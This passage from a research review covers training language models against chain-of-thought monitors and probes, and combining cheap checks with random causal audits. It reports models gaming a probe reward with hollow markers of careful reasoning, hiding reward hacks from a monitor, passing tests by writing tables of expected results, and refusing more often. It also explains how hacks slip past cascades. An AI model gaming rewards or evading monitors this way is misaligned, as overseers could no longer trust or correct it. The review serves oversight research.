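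The researchers found no sign of the most obvious shortcut, making fewer claims. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. They conclude that correcting claims was easier to learn than evading the probe, but say this could change with more training.

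### The same idea with the opposite result

A Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had a very different outcome. It trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers to reach a target number. A linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 responses raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

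They then trained with the probe in several ways. The model often gave more than one answer, so the table shows the accuracy of its first answer.

| Use of the probe in training | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only reward, starting from a model already trained with a correctness checker | 23.6% | 55.0% before |
| Only reward, starting from a model trained on example solutions | 7.3% | 29.0% before |
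| Multiplied by the checker's reward | 61.1% | 58.3% with the checker alone |
| Selecting four of eight rollouts, with the checker as reward | 59.8% | 58.3% with the checker alone |

(The 55.0% and 58.3% are for the same model in separate evaluations.)

When the probe's score was the only reward, it rose to 0.99 in both runs while accuracy fell sharply. The project's reported accuracy losses of 25 and 22 percentage points come from different measures. The 25-point loss was recorded during training, and the same run lost 31 points on the test in the table.

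The scoring model was less stable than in the two earlier projects because Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round. The same text could therefore get a different score as training went on. This drift may have contributed to the collapse, but the clearest failure was in the text. In the second run, every response came to contain at least three markers of careful reasoning, such as numbered steps or "this works", compared with 15% of responses from the checker-trained model. These markers had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness in the checker-trained model's data, but almost no correlation after training on the probe. A frozen scorer would have scored the same misleading text, so freezing it would probably not have prevented the collapse.

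The project also reports that the probe's direction began to affect the model's behavior. After training on the probe, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with that direction added to the activations than with a random direction added. This is weak evidence because the test used only 97 prompts and the effect reversed at a higher strength.

Multiplying by the checker's reward limited how much the model could gain by fooling the probe, because a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1. With rollout selection, the reward still came from the checker. Both variants avoided the collapse, but neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one response per problem. Selection also cut the average number of answers per response from 1.83 to 0.91.

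It isn't clear why the probe reward worked in one project and failed in the other. Prasad and colleagues froze the scorer, but they also used a model 24 times as large, probes that read the whole correction instead of one token, and separate ratings for legibility and relevance. The Stanford project didn't repeat the probe-reward experiment with its larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Extra constraints can also replace one problem with another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model earned reward when an automatic checker found that its answers were supported by source documents. The model learned to copy from the sources. A KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals increased. Penalizing copying directly was worse, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of questions.

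### Changing where the credit goes

A causal score can also guide training without becoming part of the reward. Khandoga and colleagues use their masking scores to divide credit within a rollout. Within each response, they rescale the importance scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then

weight = 0.5 + 3.5 × rescaled importance

The update multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. If three spans have importance scores of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.05, their weights are 4.0, 1.9 and 0.5. Tokens in the final answer have a weight of 1.5, and other text outside the selected spans has a weight of 1. The least important span therefore gets less credit than text that was never tested.

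This design does little to reward inflated importance scores. In every response with at least two different scores, one span gets a weight of 4.0 and another gets 0.5, however strongly the reasoning affects the answer. The weights also don't change which rollouts get a positive advantage.

The method matched the ordinary method's final accuracy after 100–225 of 500 updates, depending on the model. But Khandoga and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasoning became more faithful. Concentrating credit on useful calculations could help the model solve problems without making it disclose anything new.

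### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Jia and colleagues change the update instead. Rollouts, rewards and advantages stay the same, so there is no monitor score for the model to raise or lower. They tested four ways to discourage the model from taking its answer directly from the prompt:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt when the model recomputes the rollout for the update.
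- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but blocks the learning signal through the same connections.
- The CoT gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the training loss, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In the first experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess without mentioning it. All four interventions made the guessed number appear more often in the reasoning, and the CoT gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

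Counting how often the number appears is a weak test of disclosure, because a model that solves the problem honestly will write the same number whenever the guess is correct. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the guess in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt. With the CoT gradient and the two masks, it depended on the reasoning about as much as on the prompt, or more.

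In the second experiment, a model repaired programs and could earn reward by writing a table of the expected test results. Models learned this hack under every training method. Their programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Models trained in the ordinary way or with the gradient mask almost never revealed the table in their reasoning. Models trained with the other three interventions revealed it much more often, so a monitor could detect the hack even though training had not removed it.

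In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. The CoT gradient did not make the model follow fewer hints. But when the model did follow one, its reasoning eventually contained the hinted value about 90% of the time, and the rate of explicit acknowledgments stayed stable. Ordinary training made both less common. The two masks required too much compute to test at this scale.

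### Rewarding information about the output

In October, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed a reward based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The aim is to make the reasoning reveal as much as possible about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each rollout,

reward = [ln P(output | prompt, own reasoning) − ln(average P(output | prompt, reasoning))] / length of output

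The average covers the reasoning of every rollout for the same prompt. Suppose that, in four rollouts for 17 × 24, the answer 408 has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning in two of them and 0.1 after the reasoning in the other two. The average is 0.5, so the reward for answering 408 in either of the first two is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, before dividing by length. If the probability is 0.9 in all four rollouts, the reward is zero, because 408 is equally likely after every chain of thought.

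The method caps the reward for rollouts that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain of thought. Without this limit, the model could earn reward by developing a private code in which an innocuous phrase signals a particular output.

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could restore reasoning that had become too short. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, and a language model's rating of the completeness and readability of that reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the method then reversed 56% of this drop on graduate-level science questions, while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it reversed 24%. The ratings are an independent measure because the reward didn't use them, but the initial drop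 was small.

The second test addressed reward hacking more directly. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to hide its hacks from a chain-of-thought monitor. They used held-out unit tests to identify the hacks.

| Further training | Recall on hacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 3.9% | – |
| Mutual information without the limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |
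| Mutual information with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The limited version also had the highest rate of genuinely correct programs, at 48.6%. Its reasoning was about as long as that of the model rewarded for length, so length accounts for little of the gain. A monitor would still miss 63% of the remaining hacks.

The paper distinguishes two ways the model can improve. It can reveal what it was already doing, or replace that behavior with another that is easier to describe. The reward does not depend on which it does. In the coding experiment, the higher rate of correct programs suggests that the model replaced some of its behavior as well as revealing it.

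### Is influential reasoning also truthful?

A model's reasoning can determine its answer but omit why the model wrote that reasoning. This happened when Macar and colleagues moved reasoning from a prompt with a hint to one without it, and in Yan and Hewitt's length task.

Blocking the path from the prompt to the answer doesn't close this gap, because the reasoning can still draw on the prompt. A model can read 408 from the label "Problem 408", write plausible arithmetic that ends in 408, and take its answer from the arithmetic. The answer then depends entirely on the reasoning, even though the label doesn't appear in the reasoning.

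The results are better when the hack is visible in the output. A table of expected test results is long and specific, so reasoning that mentions it makes the output much more predictable. Restricting the information flow and rewarding mutual information therefore both favor reasoning that includes the table. A copied number, however, looks exactly like a calculated one, so neither method does much to favor reasoning that discloses where the number came from. This may be why the CoT gradient often brought the hinted value into the reasoning but only kept explicit acknowledgments stable.

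*Truthful or Fabricated?* finds that preference optimization, which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model rates highly, can make the model's explanations less faithful. The reward model can judge whether an explanation is appropriate, but it can't check whether the explanation matches how the model actually decided.

The mutual-information reward also cannot distinguish a copied answer from a calculated one. If one of the two rollouts that reached 408 calculated it and the other copied the label, both receive a reward of 0.59. To tell them apart, an overseer would have to change the label and see which answer changes with it.

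## How should cheap checks and causal audits be combined in a training run?

An overseer doesn't have to choose between a cheap check and a causal test. In a cascade, a proxy check scores every rollout and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive check, which settles them. If the first check costs c₁ per rollout, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of all rollouts, then

average cost per rollout = c₁ + f × c₂

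Suppose the second check is an input swap with five new attempts at each problem, which takes about as much compute as generating five traces. Testing every rollout would add 500% to the compute used for generation. If a probe that uses negligible compute selects 2% of rollouts for the test, the test adds only 10%.

The cascade saves less compute as hacking spreads. Once the probe flags 90% of rollouts, the same cascade adds 450% to compute, and the overseer has to test a random sample of the flagged rollouts instead of all of them.

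### Measured savings

The best measurements come from cascades that screen what users send to a model, not training rollouts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put a probe in front of a large classifier to detect requests for help with biological weapons. This cut the computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. At some settings, the pair did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two made different mistakes, so the probe removed more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

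*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test of a similar design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the outcome. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier classifier that read everything. Passing on 5.5% of traffic would explain only an 18-fold saving, so the rest of the 40-fold saving probably came from a newer, better optimized second classifier. Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

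The compute used by the first check matters as much as the share of exchanges it passes to the second. In an intermediate version, the first check was a language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. It passed on only about 10% of exchanges but accounted for 77% of the total compute.

A cascade can also pass on the uncertain cases instead of the highest-scoring ones. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, using their probe to classify cases with scores outside them and a language model to classify those in between. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the error was lower than for either method alone, although the error bars were wide and overlapped. They also report beating Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula above, that would mean passing on about 2% of cases, so the two figures seem to come from different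 settings.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe as a first check and sent the cases with scores closest to the median to a second monitor. This combination performed as well as several language-model monitors with a half to a third of the compute, but not as well as the strongest one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, which is too few for a monitor that works alone. A first check can run at a much higher false-positive rate, because its false alarms only use extra compute.

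In all four cases the second check was another classifier. Using a causal test instead should save compute in the same way, but none of these studies tested that or trained a model against the cascade.

### Cases the second check never sees

If a cascade sends only high-scoring samples to its second check, its recall can't exceed that of the first. If the first check is a probe that catches 48% of hacks, the cascade catches at most 48%, even if the second check is perfect. Cunningham and colleagues warn in their cost-saving study that an attacker can avoid the strong check by getting the weak one to score a prompt as confidently harmless. A cascade with two thresholds likewise misses any hack that scores below the lower one.

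During training, a penalty favors the hacks that fall into this gap. This can't be detected from the cascade's own records. If 180 of 200 flags are real hacks, 90% of flags are correct, and that figure can hold steady while a new kind of hack with low scores spreads through the rest of the batch. A drop in the number of flags is also ambiguous, since the model may be hacking less or the probe may be missing more hacks.

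The 0.05% flag rate on Claude's traffic has the same limitation, because it doesn't count harmful exchanges that got through. Cunningham and colleagues looked for those by having people attack the system, and the attackers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours. Such red-teaming shows how hard it is to find a miss, but it doesn't measure how many misses a training run contains.

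### Auditing unflagged rollouts

A random audit can estimate that number. The overseer applies the causal test to a random sample of the rollouts that the proxy did not flag. Suppose a stretch of training produces 10,000 rollouts:

| | Rollouts | Tested | Hacks found | Estimated hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Unflagged | 9,800 | 300 | 6 | 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 186 | 376 |

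Six of the 300 audited cases that the proxy had not flagged were hacks, a rate of 2%. At that rate, the proxy missed about 196 hacks among all 9,800 unflagged cases. It therefore caught about 180 of 376 hacks, a recall of 48%.

That estimate is rough because it rests on six cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share of hacks among unflagged rollouts is 0.7% to 4.3%, which implies about 70 to 420 missed hacks and a recall of 30% to 71%. With four times as many audits and the same 2% rate, the interval for recall would narrow to 38% to 59%.

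If each test takes five trace-lengths, the 500 tests add 25% to the compute used to generate the rollouts. The reduced resampling test takes 100 trace-lengths, so running it 500 times would take five times as much compute as the rollouts. An overseer can therefore audit for a known kind of hack fairly often, but can audit the importance of reasoning steps only on a much smaller sample.

An audit that finds nothing still leaves some doubt. If a share p of unflagged rollouts are hacks, the chance that n audits all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

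upper limit for p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean audits, the rate of missed hacks is probably below 1%. But 1% of 9,800 is 98 missed hacks, so recall could still be as low as 65%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the overseer would need about 1,470 clean audits. The 300 audits would also probably miss very rare hacks, since they have only a 3% chance of including one that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

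Lawyers use the same design when software sorts documents for a court case. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes the "elusion test", which samples the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. ACEDS also warns that sampling only these documents can lead to an overestimate of recall. In the example, an overseer who assumed that all 200 flags were real would calculate a recall of 51% instead of 48%. If only 100 were real, the calculation would still give 51%, but the true recall would be 34%.

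Audits can be more precise if they sample more heavily from groups where hacks are more common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shortens its confidence intervals by choosing how many labeled examples to take from each type of response. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged rollouts with the highest scores contain 100 hacks, and the other 8,800 contain 96. Testing 74 from the first group and 226 from the second, then scaling each result by group size, reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed hacks from 79 to 70. The gain is modest, and audits should still sample the lowest-scoring rollouts because the cheap check may have a blind spot there.

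### Correcting a proxy's average

Audits can also correct a proxy's average score, using a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels:

corrected average = average score of all rollouts − average of (score − audit result) in the audited sample

The second term estimates how far the proxy is off on average. The audited sample must be random and drawn from all rollouts, flagged and unflagged alike. With N rollouts and n audits, the 95% interval is

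± 1.96 × √( variance of (score − audit result) / n + variance of score / N )

Suppose the proxy scores flagged rollouts 1 and the rest 0, and it flags 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The overseer audits 500 rollouts at random, of which 15 happen to be flagged. The audit finds 13 hacks among the flagged rollouts and 10 among the 485 unflagged ones.

| | Calculation | Estimated hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 200 / 10,000 | 2.0% |
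| Audits alone | 23 / 500 | 4.6% ± 1.8 |
| Corrected average | 2.0% − (15 − 23) / 500 | 3.6% ± 1.4 |

The proxy's estimate alone is too low because the proxy misses many hacks. Flagged rollouts happened to make up 3% of the audited sample instead of 2%, and the correction accounts for the difference. Audits alone would need about 890 rollouts to reach the same precision.

The earlier design also used 500 tests, and its estimate was 3.8% ± 1.6. The estimate was slightly less precise because the design used 200 of them on flagged rollouts, where the proxy was usually right. But the overseer can also use those 200 tests to decide which flagged rollouts to act on.

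A poor proxy can make the corrected average worse than audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ:

estimate = audit average + λ × (average score of all rollouts − average score in the audited sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the original correction. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 4.6% − 0.5%, or 4.1%. With the best λ and many unaudited rollouts, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between proxy and audit. Bogdan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between receiver-head attention and resampling. A proxy with that correlation would reduce the variance by only about 5%.

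The overseer has to estimate λ from the same few audits, which adds error. *PPI++* claimed that its intervals always improve on labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to be above 1/√(n − 2) for the intervals to improve on labels alone, which is 0.2 for 27 audits and 0.06 for 300. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labels for reporting corrected figures. Even that is too few for rare hacks, because at a hack rate of 3.8%, 15 random audits would contain no hacks more often than not.

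It is tempting to skip fresh audits and reuse the error rates measured before training. The usual formula is

hack rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If recall was 80% and the false-positive rate was 0.2% before training, correcting a 2% flag rate for these errors gives an estimate of 2.3%. But if training has lowered recall to 48%, the true rate is 3.8%. The correction formula also uses fresh labels less efficiently than prediction-powered inference, which has a smaller variance in large samples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

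### What to track during a run

None of these studies combined a cascade, random audits and a regularly retrained proxy in one training run with long reasoning. The savings from cascades have been measured, and the audit calculations follow from standard statistics. The advice on when to respond is a judgment based on those measurements and calculations, and on training experiments such as those by Wong and colleagues, whose model answered without a chain of thought.

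The most direct sign of whether the proxy still works is how well it agrees with the audits at each checkpoint. For reward hacks, agreement is measured by the proxy's recall and false-positive rate. For important steps, it could be measured by the rank correlation between the proxy's scores and the resampling results. At 256 rollouts per update, 10,000 rollouts cover about 39 updates, so one comparison per 10,000 rollouts gives about ten in a run of 400 updates. Spreading 300 audits of unflagged rollouts evenly over those 39 updates means testing about eight per update.

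With so few hacks in each audit, small changes mean little. If one audit of 300 finds two missed hacks and the next finds six, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. It is safer to set a limit before the run and compare it with the whole confidence interval. Suppose the limit is 1% missed hacks among unflagged rollouts:

- Six hacks in 300 audits gives an interval of 0.7–4.3%. The limit lies inside it, so the overseer should audit more.
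- Twenty-four hacks in 1,200 audits gives 1.3–3.0%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the overseer should act.

Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, each audit has up to a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over ten audits is up to about 22%. Taking a second sample before any drastic step would rule out most of them.

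Another sign is representation drift, a change in the probe's score on the same text. Measuring drift requires no causal labels, so it can be done on far more rollouts than the audits can cover. The probe that Wong and colleagues trained on actual hacks drifted by about zero on repeated seeds and by −0.32 on new ones. In a similar setup, a fall of 0.1 would therefore be a clear warning.

Neither sign can replace the other. Semantic evasion came before drift in those experiments, so steady scores on the same text don't mean the probe is catching the hacks. Drift also occurred in a run without hacking, where an audit would have found no missed hacks. Rescoring a fixed set of known hacks and clean rollouts at each checkpoint would reveal drift early.

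A third thing to watch is new clusters of outputs, which can point to behavior nobody thought to test for. Wong and colleagues built an automated analysis that could be adapted for this. A language model compares training rollouts with control responses and lists the features that distinguish them. The analysis then merges duplicate features and scores rollouts for each one.

Linking a feature to the monitor's mistakes takes many labels. For example, Wong and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.12 between the share of comments in the code and the judge's accuracy on hacks. Detecting a correlation that weak would usually take about 540 known hacks, far more than a single audit provides. Tracking how common each feature becomes takes no causal labels, but a new feature can be harmless, since training changes a model's style in many ways. An overseer can check by separately auditing rollouts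 that have the new feature. If 60 of them contain no hacks, the hack rate among such rollouts is probably below 5%.

Each sign calls for a different response:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The limit lies inside the audit's interval | Too few audits | Audit more rollouts |
| Missed hacks exceed the limit, but scores on the same text are steady | Semantic evasion | Retrain the proxy on the missed hacks |
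| Scores on the same text fall | Representation drift | Retrain the probe on current activations, or read them from a frozen copy |
| A new cluster grows | Unknown | Audit that cluster separately |
| Missed hacks stay above the limit after retraining | The proxy can't keep up | Halt the run and repair the environment |

Halting a run is expensive, but waiting lets each update reinforce the hacks that the monitor misses. After a halt, it makes sense to restart from a checkpoint saved before the estimated rate rose, since filtering out hacks afterwards recovered only part of the lost accuracy in experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues. A single confirmed case of a model tampering with systems outside its task would justify a halt, whatever the estimated rate.

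### Should audits retrain the proxy?

The simplest rule is to keep audit results out of training. The model then receives no reward for passing the causal test, so the audit remains a fair measure of the proxy. But when an audit reveals hacks that the proxy misses, the penalty still relies on the old proxy, and training continues to reward those hacks.

Retraining may not take many examples. McKenzie and colleagues first trained probes on synthetic conversations, then added real ones from the setting where they would use the probes. As few as 32 real examples, half of them positive, improved the results. With more, the probes outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples, so retraining a proxy should probably include its old training data.

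If 2% of rollouts are missed hacks, finding 16 of them takes about 800 random audits. Searching for rollouts that resemble the first few would be quicker, but the results wouldn't be a random sample, so they couldn't be used to estimate recall.

Retraining the proxy can repeat the cascade's problem at the level of the audit, because training can now favor hacks that the audit also misses. Suppose the audit swaps hints, so it detects only hacks that depend on a hint. The retrained proxy learns to catch those, and a penalty then makes them less common. A hack that exploits a flaw in the checker passes both the proxy and the audit, so it keeps its full reward and can spread. The audits would find fewer and fewer missed hacks even if this one were spreading.

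The pressure should be weaker than if the audit result were part of the reward, because a few hundred labels influence the model only through the next version of the proxy. Nobody has measured how much weaker. The closest evidence comes from a probe that Wong and colleagues trained on hacks from earlier runs. It suppressed hacking in new runs but still drifted. They trained it only once, so the experiment doesn't show what repeated retraining would do. Less of the pressure should reach the model if the proxy only raises alarms, or screens rollouts instead of penalizing them.

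Retraining also creates a statistical problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the predictions don't depend on the labels used to correct them, but a proxy will look too accurate on audits it was trained on. The overseer can avoid this by using each new batch of audits to measure the current proxy before using that batch to train the next one.

Those fresh audits take additional work. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses a cascade of probes to stop AI agents early when they are likely to fail, makes a similar point about certifying its probes. The number of random rollouts needed to collect a given number of examples is roughly that number divided by the rate at which the examples occur. At a hack rate of 3.8%, the overseer would have to test about 1,300 random rollouts to measure a new proxy's recall on 50 hacks.

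Careful timing fixes the statistical problem but does not remove the pressure that training puts on the main audit. To address that pressure, the overseer can reserve a different causal test, such as a second checker without the suspected flaw, and never use its results for training. Another language-model judge would be a weaker choice, because the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training still lost much of their accuracy. If the reserved test finds hacks among rollouts that the main audit passed, the overseer should stop retraining on the main audit until it is repaired.
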